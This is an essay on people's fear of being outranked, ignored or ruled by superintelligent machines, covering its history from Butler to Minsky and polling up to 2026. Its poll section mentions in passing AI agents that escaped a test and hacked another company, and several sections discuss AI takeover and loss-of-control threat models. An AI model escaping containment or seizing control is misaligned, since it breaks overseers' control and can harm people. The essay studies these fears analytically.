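# The Fear of Being Subordinated by Superintelligence: Status, Irrelevance and Loss of Control

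## What would it mean to be subordinated by a machine?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release from the Future of Life Institute, uses the word slightly more broadly, for any AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute is a think tank that wants governments to prohibit the technology until it is safe and controllable.

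People who worry about superintelligence often talk about extinction or mass unemployment, but many also fear that humans will end up below machines. Subordination here means ranking below machines in ability, attention or power. A machine can rank above people in one of these but not another. An AI could be better than everyone at mathematics and still follow human orders. A fairly crude automated system can decide who gets a loan even though it surpasses people at very little.

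Public warnings tend to mix these fears together. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI Going Rogue?*, quote the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in AI training. The institute warned of minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Its later press release lists economic displacement, disempowerment, lost dignity, lost control and extinction in a single sentence. Ordinary users also mix distinct fears. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of online posts about chatbots, describes someone who listened to experts on AI risk and was terrified by the idea of systems vastly better than humans. That person began to question their own existence and to panic about dying young.

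### Three fears

The fear of being outranked is about ability, and it doesn't depend on the machine doing anything harmful. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, allows for this fear. The paper starts with two familiar dangers: that humans could not contain or switch off a superintelligence, and that its goals would not fit human values. It then adds the erosion of human exceptionalism. If intelligence is no longer unique to humans, moral and legal systems that assume it is will need rethinking, even if the machine behaves perfectly.

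Someone can also fear that machines, and a society that runs on them, will have no use for people and pay them no attention. This differs from fear of unemployment, because a person with a generous income may still mind that nobody needs their work, advice or company. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* (2026) makes this distinction for individual workers by modeling job insecurity, threats to professional identity and threats to meaningfulness as separate experiences that the prospect of replacement can set off.

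The remaining fear is of living under a machine's power. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), distinguishes several things this could involve:

- Domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people (philosophers disagree about what makes this bad, and about whether unused power counts).
- Incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build a decent life.
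- Disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes.

Bales also borrows the example of a basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit. This power seems fine, and it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the players. So "it would have power over us" doesn't yet describe a harm, and people who use the phrase may have quite different harms in mind.

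All of these fears concern what people could lose while still alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which humans stay numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. To meet the paper's definition, people must have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives and challenge decisions, with no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI isn't enough. Scientific American's 2023 essay *AI Is an Existential Threat* describes a milder loss, in which people hand so many everyday judgements to algorithms that they get worse at judging. The essay dismisses catastrophe based on what AI systems could do in 2023, and they have become more capable since, but its distinction between humanity dying out and being diminished doesn't depend on what AI could do then.

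Disenfranchisement could still raise the risk of human extinction. Bales points out that many decisions are currently made by people who care whether humanity survives, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard.

An argument that ties ability to power probably explains much of the mixing of the two fears. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs it from the statements of people who are pessimistic about AI. In this argument, AI will surpass human intelligence, and a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones. Humans therefore would not be able to control the AI, negotiate with it or contest what it does, which would leave them open to manipulation, abuse and catastrophe. Someone who accepts every step from the machine's higher rank to human subjection will fear both, but they remain different things to fear, and the steps between them are open to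 dispute. Bales, for example, concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative.

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) defines human disempowerment as the loss of humanity's current autonomy and dominance in relation to other beings. Combining the two in one definition can hide the difference between them. Autonomy means running one's own life, while dominance means standing above others. It seems possible to lose dominance and keep autonomy.

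### Four imagined futures

One way to find out which fear a person has is to vary the future and see when the fear goes away. The physicist Max Tegmark did something similar in his book *Life 3.0*, whose twelve scenarios Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. They include a Benevolent Dictator that runs society by strict rules most people approve of, a Zookeeper that keeps some humans around to lament their fate, and an Enslaved God that humans confine and use to produce wealth. Four futures are enough for the purpose here:

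- A hostile ruler governs people against their interests.
- A kind ruler governs them well.
- An indifferent superior pursues its own objectives and takes no account of people.
- An obedient superior outperforms people at everything and does as they tell it.

"Kind" and "hostile" describe how the system treats people, and they don't assume that it feels anything.

| Imagined future | Outranked in ability? | Ignored or not needed? | Under its power? | In danger of death or injury? |
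|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile ruler | Yes | No, it watches people closely | Yes | Yes |
| Kind ruler | Yes | Partly: it looks after people but does not need them | Yes | No |
| Indifferent superior | Yes | Yes | Partly: it could overrule people, but has no interest in governing them | Possibly |
| Obedient superior | Yes | Partly: it follows their instructions but does their work better | No, as long as people can still direct it | No, unless people misuse it |

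The table has no column for unemployment because people could have an income or lack one in any of these futures. The comparison works best if the reader imagines having a secure income.

The "possibly" for the indifferent superior reflects a disagreement. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to be deadly don't claim to know in detail what it would do. They expect that at some point it would divert resources away from human use or take some other action incompatible with human life. On their view, an indifferent superior is about as dangerous as a hostile one. Someone else might imagine an indifferent superior that leaves people alone, much as humans leave most insects alone.

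Humans are outranked in all four futures, so rank alone can't explain why a person would dread one and accept another. Someone who is happy with the obedient superior but troubled by the other three evidently cares about control, attention or safety rather than about being outperformed. Someone troubled by the obedient superior does seem to care about status, since that future offers little else to object to. They may care about the other things too, which is a reason to ask how much worse they find the hostile ruler.

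The other rows help narrow down what a person fears. Replacing the hostile ruler with the kind one removes the danger but not the power. If that also removes the fear, the person was afraid of mistreatment and doesn't much mind being ruled. Someone who would prefer the kind ruler to a harmless but indifferent superior apparently minds neglect more than being ruled.

The obedient superior, a machine that is more capable than people but follows their orders, is the hardest case to describe fairly, because people can dislike it for reasons unrelated to rank. They may doubt that it would stay obedient. They may distrust whoever gives the orders. In Tegmark's Enslaved God scenario, the results are good or bad depending on the human controllers. Or they may miss being useful, which is related to status but not the same. One way to set these reasons aside is to imagine a machine that could outdo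 everyone but that nobody ever switches on. Anyone who still dislikes it presumably dislikes the ranking itself.

The obedient superior can also erode human control without ever disobeying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that hand more and more decisions to AI to avoid falling behind competitors. Each step looks sensible and saves time or money. Once AI systems set the pace, people need still more AI to keep up, and eventually they are "passengers" in an economy they cannot manage. A questionnaire that used the obedient superior to measure concern about status would have to rule out this loss of control explicitly.

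### Threat and anxiety in questionnaires

Psychologists have mostly studied these fears with concepts they developed for other purposes. Research on relations between human groups distinguishes two kinds of perceived threat, and Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) applied the distinction to robots in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to human safety, jobs or resources. An identity threat, which some papers call a symbolic threat, is a perceived danger to what makes humans distinct or valued.

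Identity threat is the closer of the two to subordination, but it matches only loosely. A machine that looked and talked exactly like a person might blur the line between human and machine without being better at anything. Neither definition clearly covers the worry that a well-behaved machine would be in charge.

AI anxiety is a broader notion still: fear or unease about AI, as questionnaires measure it. *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* (2026) defines it by reference to a perceived loss of control over AI systems, which makes it sound like a fear of subordination. The most relevant evidence is what the questionnaires actually ask. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* (2026), a review of studies that used the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, traces that scale to work by Wang and Wang in 2019. The full version has 21 items,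 and *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* (2026) lists how they divide:

- Eight are about learning to use AI.
- Six are about losing one's job to it.
- Four are about "sociotechnical blindness", roughly the risks of AI in society.
- Three are about unease with humanlike AI.

No group of items is devoted to rank or to being ignored.

Respondents rate each item from 1 to 7, so totals run from 21 to 147, with a midpoint of 84. Someone who strongly agrees with every item on learning and jobs and strongly disagrees with the rest scores 105. Someone who strongly agrees with every item on AI's risks to society and on humanlike machines, but strongly disagrees with those on learning and jobs, scores 63. A high total is therefore weak evidence that a person fears subordination, and a low total doesn't rule it out.

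### Feeling powerless and losing control

"Loss of control" has a technical meaning in discussions of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This describes an event in the world, whereas a person's sense of control is the feeling that their own choices decide what happens to them.

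Losing control and feeling that one has lost it can occur separately. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, the Protector God, people have lost control to an all-powerful AI that intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in charge, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. The reverse is common today. Some of the chatbot users in the study of online posts ask whether their embarrassing chats will ever disappear, and how long their anxiety will last after they delete their accounts. They feel a loss of control that seems permanent to them, though no AI system has escaped anyone's control.

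The February report focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. It separates this from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control. A superior AI that obeyed people could still cause passive loss, but it could hardly cause active loss.

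*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most writing on the subject for leaving control undefined. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control over the AI itself then matters less than whether people can still get what they care about, such as a dependable food supply. Under this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it if AI causes enough disruption, and the AI involved could be far below superintelligence. Control also comes in degrees, and one group may keep it while another loses it.

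This seems closer to what people mean when they complain of powerlessness, although it still describes what they can do, not how they feel. It is also very broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses of this kind have been possible for a long time. Most people who work on AI risk intend the narrower meaning, which is how the phrase is used from here on.

### Cause, likelihood and badness

When a person says "I'm afraid that machines will rule us," we can separately ask what causes the fear, how likely machine rule is, and whether it would be bad. The usual formula for risk, which Bareis and colleagues give as the amount of loss times the probability that it occurs, covers only the last two questions.

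Finding the psychological cause of a feeling of threat doesn't show whether the threat is real. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* cites research on Germany in which the proportion of immigrants people believed to be there predicted hostility towards immigrants, but the actual proportion did not. It also notes that actual threats, such as a poor economy, can increase hostility.

Bareis and colleagues observe that researchers have compared humans with machines, as competitors, ever since Alan Turing proposed his imitation game. This habit may help explain why people picture AI as a rival. But how AI systems will behave depends on how people build, train and deploy them. The history of the picture is poor evidence about that, so it doesn't justify the popular dismissal of worries about AI.

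The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open how likely loss of control is. Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. They disagree because they have different expectations about future AI systems' capabilities, behaviour and deployment. In February, the report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Later in the year, the Singapore Consensus similarly said that the evidence concerned component capabilities, not systems that could cause a full loss of control.

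Even if humans are certain to lose control to machines, the claim that this would be bad needs its own argument. Bales mostly leaves that question aside, but he remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democratic public losing it. Humans lose control in both cases, but many of the dictator's subjects might welcome his loss of power.

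## When did people begin to fear that machines would outrank them?

People were describing machines as humanity's future superiors by the 1860s. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published his theory of evolution, Samuel Butler applied it to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler was a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, and he signed the letter Cellarius. He compared the rapid progress from the lever to the great steamships with the slow progress of animals and plants. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would one day serve machines as intellect serves humans. He concluded that people were creating their own successors.

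Butler expressed two of the three fears, loss of status and loss of control. In time, he wrote, "we shall find ourselves the inferior race", weaker than the machines and worse at self-control, since machines would feel no jealousy or greed. The machines would also rule, and humans would become to them what horses and dogs are to humans. People would probably live better than before, because the machines would depend on them for feeding, repair and reproduction. Butler's machines are like the kind ruler, except that they need their subjects, so the fear of being unneeded is missing.

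The letter is at least partly a joke. Butler claims that meat-eating has added far more to farm animals' happiness than it has taken away, and he ends by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine. If anyone objects that society couldn't manage without them, he says, that only proves people are already enslaved. Here Butler anticipates current worries about gradual dependence on AI. The letter shows that the idea existed in 1863, but a satire is weak evidence of how many people took it seriously. Butler later reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country has destroyed its modern machinery to avoid such a future.

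The Czech writer Karel Čapek added the fear of no longer being needed. His play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory sells huge numbers of robots, artificial workers made of something like living tissue. Its director hopes to free everyone from toil, but people stop having children, and one character says this is because humans have become superfluous. The robots then revolt, calling humans parasites and themselves stronger and more intelligent. They kill everyone except a builder who still works with his hands.

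*R.U.R.* therefore contains all three fears, along with physical danger. It is less clear that its audiences feared machines. The robots begin as exploited labourers, and Čapek wrote the play three years after the Russian Revolution, so a theatregoer could have feared the workers, or sided with them, without thinking much about technology.

### Turing on being humbled

Electronic computers made the subject less fanciful. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* describes how newspapers in the mid-1940s greeted the first "electronic brains", which were room-sized machines full of vacuum tubes, with warnings that the "controlled monster" could soon become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs".

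The mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, linked this fear to human pride. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) answers a list of objections to the idea that machines could think. In one, which Turing calls the "heads in the sand" objection, people find the consequences too dreadful, so they hope and believe that machines can't think. Turing thought this feeling affected most people who considered the matter at all. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably *necessarily* superior, because then they can't lose their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be especially strong among intellectuals, who value thinking highly and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

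Turing thought the objection called for consolation, perhaps in the transmigration of souls, rather than refutation. He was right that the objection fails as an argument about what machines can do, since a dreadful outcome may still be possible. But this doesn't settle whether the outcome would be dreadful, or for whom.

Turing came closer to that question in a BBC radio talk in May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* If machines came to think better than people, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", even if people could keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. This is the case of the obedient superior, and the talk is the clearest early statement that being outranked could hurt people who were still in charge. Turing compared the prospect to being superseded by the pig or the rat. He thought nobody worried about that because it would take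 millions of years, whereas thinking machines would probably arrive within a thousand years if they arrived at all.

In a second talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing questions the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He argues that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. He doesn't say whether they would rule well. He predicts that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thinks this fear would probably be mistaken, since there would be plenty of work in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

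Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Turing's predictions. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed them in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". Others read them as serious satire of intellectuals who were protecting their own standing. On that reading, Turing was mostly describing a fear he saw in other people, and he may even have enjoyed the prospect of seeing them humbled.

His guess about intellectuals fits at least one well-known later case. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Melanie Mitchell describes a meeting at Google where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told a room of engineers that he was terrified. Years earlier, he had been shaken by a program that composed convincing music in the style of great composers. He was troubled that the human qualities he most admired might turn out to be easy to mechanise. One professor doesn't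 establish a pattern, but a survey could test whether clever people mind more.

### The remark about pets

The best-known line about machine rule is probably "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Writers usually credit it to Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute.

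In the article, the remark follows a discussion of computers that run the economy or the nuclear defences. Minsky worries that such a computer could come to put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. It would be hard to unplug, because switching off a system that runs a whole economy is "like cutting off its food supply". Once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance". The remark mainly expresses a fear of living under a machine's power. It also assumes that being a pet is one of the better outcomes, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow has since disputed.

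Darrach puts Minsky's line about pets in quotation marks, and Princeton Alumni Weekly's obituary of Minsky, *Lives*, repeats it as something he told *Life*. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* has a gloomier version from around 1967, in which Minsky predicts that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". Minsky believed that *Life* had misquoted him, according to Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. But historians usually connect his complaint with a different quotation, a forecast that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. It isn't clear that he also disowned the line about pets.

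There are other reasons not to rely on the exact wording, and the evidence supports little more than calling it "attributed to Minsky". Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claims that the robot could, with the right equipment, spend months exploring the moon without instructions, although it needed a separate computer in a nearby room to push a block off a platform.

A less famous passage in the article is closer to Turing's first talk. Minsky's colleagues thought that even if no catastrophe occurred, a machine more intelligent than humans would deal "a severe shock to man's sense of his own worth". They distinguished this shock from the danger of losing control, whereas the line about pets mixes the two.

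### A fourth blow to human pride

Sigmund Freud had already supplied a history into which that shock could fit. In *A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis* (1917), he argued that science had dealt three blows to humanity's love of itself:

- Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe.
- Darwin showed that humans are animals, related to other species.
- Freud's own psychoanalysis showed that people are not masters of their own minds, because much of what goes on there is unconscious.

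The list is suspiciously convenient for Freud, because it places him beside Copernicus and Darwin and lets him explain resistance to his theories as hurt pride. The history is also doubtful. Educated medieval Christians believed in nine orders of angels, all more intelligent than humans, as C. S. Lewis describes in *The Discarded Image* (1964). Being at the centre of the universe was not obviously an honour either. Galileo thought he was raising the Earth's standing when he denied that it was where the universe's refuse collects.

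Medieval Christians believed that angels ranked above them, which suggests that people can live with being outranked, at least when they have never expected to come first. The comparison is limited, because few of them had to compete with an angel for work or watch one do their job better, and they generally believed that the whole hierarchy served a God who cared about them.

The historian Bruce Mazlish extended Freud's list in *The Fourth Discontinuity*, a 1967 article that he later expanded into a book. He borrowed the psychologist Jerome Bruner's idea that each of Freud's blows had closed an imagined gap between humans and something else. Mazlish argued that the remaining gap lies between humans and machines. Humans evolved alongside their tools, and the same scientific concepts now help to explain both brains and computers. He thought that much of people's distrust of technology came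 from refusing to accept this continuity.

Later writers often use the "fourth blow" to mean that machines will surpass human intelligence, but Mazlish was writing about kinship between humans and machines. That kinship would threaten human identity even if machines stayed rather stupid. None of Freud's three blows, which included those from Copernicus and Darwin, put anything above humans, but a superintelligence would. People eventually got used to being animals, but this is therefore only modest evidence that they would get used to being outranked.

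In the first volume of *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders described "Promethean shame", the shame people feel before the humiliatingly high quality of the things they have made. He named it after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humanity. Anders had fled Nazi Germany and was living in California when he visited an exhibition of new technology with a friend in 1942. As they watched the machines work, the friend lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that his friend was ashamed of how clumsy his hands were compared with such precise machines.

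According to Anders, people in this state are ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured. Birth is an untidy process that nobody designed, and the person it produces can't be upgraded. People also lack the kind of immortality that a mass-produced light bulb has, since an identical bulb can replace it when it burns out.

Anders rejected the idea that people should be proud of good machines because people made them. He argued that hardly anyone who stands in front of a machine has made it. The engineers may feel pride, but everyone else sees the machine as something finished and superior.

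Promethean shame is the purest example of the fear of being outranked, if "fear" is the right word, since the machines at the exhibition threatened nobody and gave no orders. It also shows that a machine doesn't need superintelligence, or any intelligence, to provoke the feeling. But Anders's evidence was his own interpretation of one friend's gesture, and the friend may have been bored rather than ashamed.

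### Intelligence as a claim to rule

In *Intelligence: A History*, a 2017 essay in the magazine Aeon, the philosopher Stephen Cave offers a historical explanation for why people move so easily from "machines will be cleverer than us" to "machines will rule us". He argues that for more than two thousand years, powerful people have used intelligence to justify ruling others. Plato wanted philosophers to govern. Aristotle held that some people reason too poorly to direct their own lives and are natural slaves. European colonisers later claimed that their superior intellect entitled them to rule the peoples they conquered, and in the twentieth century eugenicists used intelligence tests to decide whom to sterilise. People who have absorbed the idea that the more intelligent may rule the less intelligent will naturally expect a superintelligence to rule them.

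Butler's letter fits this account well. He was a settler in a British colony, he called future humans "the inferior race", and he assumed that superior machines would hold "supremacy over the world". Turing's remarks fit it less well. He connected humanity's commanding position with its power of thought, but in the first of his 1951 talks he could imagine cleverer machines that stayed subservient.

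Drawing on an observation by the researcher Kate Crawford, Cave also suggests that white men in the West worry most about rogue AI because they are used to being at the top. Other groups, in his view, have long experience of people who claimed to be their superiors, and many face more pressing oppressors. This plausibly describes who was making the loudest public warnings in 2017, but it is much less secure as a claim about the whole population. The Pew Research Center has found in surveys that American women are more wary of AI than American men, although the questions covered much besides being ruled by AI.

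The argument also doesn't address the fear of someone who rejects the idea that intelligence gives anyone a *right* to rule but still thinks it gives them the *ability* to. Humans came to dominate chimpanzees without needing Aristotle's justification for rule by the more intelligent. Cave's history may explain why machine rule seems natural to many people, and it is related to the claim that people fear AI because they ascribe human rivalry to it.

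### Hopes that turn into fears

In 2019 Cave and the literary scholar Kanta Dihal published a broader survey of how people imagine AI, based on 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sorted these ideas into four hopes, each with a matching fear. Each hope depends on people controlling AI, and the matching fear is of what happens when they don't. The last column of the table relates each pair to the three fears of subordination.

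| Hope | Matching fear | Relation to subordination |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Little; it concerns what people turn into |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Not being needed |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | Not being needed, though by other people |
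| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against humans | Living under a machine's power |

The pairs help explain why the same technology attracts and repels the same person. Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), one of the works that Cave and Dihal cite, takes the hope of ease to its extreme. The story is horrifying even though nobody in it is cruel. Its robots exist to serve people and keep them from harm, so they do all the work, forbid anything risky, and leave their owners with nothing to do but sit.

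Being outranked has no pair of its own. This may be partly because fiction needs a plot, and a superior machine that obeys people doesn't offer much of one. Turing and Anders, who describe the feeling of being outranked most directly, didn't need a plot. Popular stories may therefore be a poor guide to how much people mind being outranked.

### Is the fear Western?

Almost all the examples so far come from Europeans and Americans, but Japanese fiction has also imagined machines rebelling. In Osamu Tezuka's comic *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial being leads a robot revolt. Many writers nevertheless contrast a fearful West with a relaxed Japan. They point to Shinto, which allows that objects can have spirits, and to Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, whose robot hero has protected humans since 1952.

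A Chinese story gives the contrast somewhat more support. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist text that scholars often date to about the fourth century, a craftsman presents King Mu with an artificial man that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king is furious and wants the craftsman executed, but he relents when the craftsman takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood and glue. The king then marvels that human skill can match nature's. He minds the figure's insolence and may mind being fooled, but he shows no sign of fearing that it will surpass him. Neither this story nor *R.U.R.* can represent a whole civilisation.

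In *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Tlili (2025) argues for a cultural explanation on theoretical grounds. He applies "monster theory", an approach from literary studies in which monsters embody the anxieties and desires of the society that invents them. One of its theses is that fear of the monster is really fear of oneself. Tlili suggests that, for AI, this could mean discomfort at human prejudices that reappear in a system's output, or people's doubts about their own competence and independence. The idea is interesting but hard to test, since almost any fear of AI can be redescribed as a fear about oneself. The claim about the West also needs a comparison between countries, which Tlili does not provide.

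In a study published in 2007, the roboticist Christoph Bartneck and colleagues used a 14-item questionnaire to compare negative attitudes towards robots among 467 people in seven countries, including Japan, China and the United States. One item was about whether robots will dominate society. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype implies. About half of the participants came from an online community for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and most of the rest were students, so the rankings may not hold for whole populations. Still, the study found no simple divide between a fearful West and a fearless East, which should have appeared even in this sample.

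Attitudes to AI in general vary a lot between countries. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries around the end of 2021, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. Japan was closer to the United States than to China, which again counts against a single East Asian outlook. The Chinese figure could reflect culture, or equally decades of rapid growth in which new technology mostly made people's lives better. The question was also about products and services, and someone who expects a great deal of good from AI may still hate the thought of coming second to it.

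## What do people today say they fear, and what do they want done?

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI could threaten human survival, and most want its development to slow down. Pollsters have hardly ever asked whether people would mind ranking below a machine that did them no harm, so much less is known about that.

### Fears in the autumn of 2026

Several organisations polled Americans in September and October 2026, after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, and after the heads of leading AI firms had called for a slowdown. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

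Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The question made people choose, so more than a third of Americans may fear AI acting by itself. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS on 16–18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

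The share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on the wording. In a September poll of over 2,000 adults for Politico, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). About 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw very little risk or none. The headline overstates the result, since people can think a disaster moderately likely without being terrified of it. The share who fear extinction falls to a third when the threshold is "high risk".

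That figure comes from an October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, which also comes closer than most to separating the fears. As The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports, Ipsos asked about several possible results of AI's growth. These shares of Americans called each one a high risk:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%.
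- The loss of many jobs: 65%.
- People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%.
- Growing economic inequality: 54%.
- Human extinction: 33%.

Almost twice as many people saw a high risk to their ability to decide things for themselves as saw a high risk of extinction. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all rated the risk to that ability as high. Losing it is part of the fear of losing control, although even an obedient AI could cause it. The answers don't measure how bad people think each outcome would be, so someone might rate extinction a low risk and still fear it most.

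Some fears of AI are mainly about politics and money. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, gives the results of an April 2026 Chapman University survey that asked 1,221 American adults about a long list of possible misfortunes. In the survey, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, almost the same share as feared that someone they love would fall seriously ill. Corrupt officials were the most common fear, at 61.1%.

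The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about control more directly. Labow (2026) published the results on 8 October in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives more of the figures. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow.

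Most people already thought AI was advancing too quickly well before the summer's incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in early May. The pollsters offered slightly different answer choices, so small differences between their results mean little. But if the incidents had frightened many previously relaxed people, the autumn figure would probably be clearly higher.

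Politics also affects the answers. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the parties had swapped places, with 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans confident, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. The White House changed hands in between, and President Trump has opposed slowing AI down. Democrats and Republicans are unlikely to have swapped their deeper feelings about being outranked by machines in under two years, so their answers probably depended partly on who was running the country.

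### Britain, before the chatbots

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) is old but is still the best survey for separating the fears. It sampled 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population, and turned the four hopes and four fears from Cave and Dihal's study of fiction into one-sentence predictions. Respondents who had heard of AI rated each prediction from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), then rated how likely it was to come true. Scores of 1–3 counted as concerned or unlikely, and scores of 8–10 as excited or likely.

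| Fear | What respondents read | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | People might rely too much on machines, which would replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Alienation | AI might cater to people's desires so well that they prefer it to human company | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Uprising | AI might make computers "more powerful than us" | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
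| Inhumanity | AI might enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

Despite its name, the uprising item mentions no revolt or injuries, so the 45% who were concerned were reacting to the idea of machines with more power than people. That is closer to a measure of subordination than anything in the 2026 polls. Respondents could still have imagined violence, and a few mentioned *The Terminator* when the researchers asked them what AI was. "Powerful" could also mean capable or in command, so the item doesn't separate concern about being outranked by machines from concern about being ruled by them.

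Being unneeded bothered people at least as much as being overpowered, and slightly more people expected it. The wording makes this result hard to interpret too. Cave and colleagues meant obsolescence to be about work and alienation to be about relationships, but they included relationships in both, which they call an oversight. Someone who gave obsolescence a 1 may have been worried about wages, loneliness or feeling useless.

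The earlier figure of 45% of Britons and today's 73% of Americans can't be read as a trend, because the countries, questions and scales differ. People will much more readily say they are "somewhat concerned" than choose one of the lowest three scores out of ten.

Cave and colleagues also asked whether people felt able to influence how AI develops, and 61.8% said they did not. When asked why, about 30% said that nobody sought or wanted their views. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Others thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did. These people already felt powerless and ignored, but by companies, scientists and politicians rather than by a superintelligence. In 2026, a truck driver similarly told the Associated Press that he expected AI to keep evolving and didn't think he could do anything to control it.

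### Other countries

In a poll of 1,800 Russian adults on 3–6 November 2026, the science site Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. About 18% called the fears definitely justified, 41% somewhat justified and 31% exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). Older Russians were more likely to call them justified (68% of those over 60, compared with 49% of those under 30). In the AP-NORC poll, young Americans were more concerned than older ones, although that question was about the speed of AI development. An explanation of why the young or the old fear AI in one country may not hold in another.

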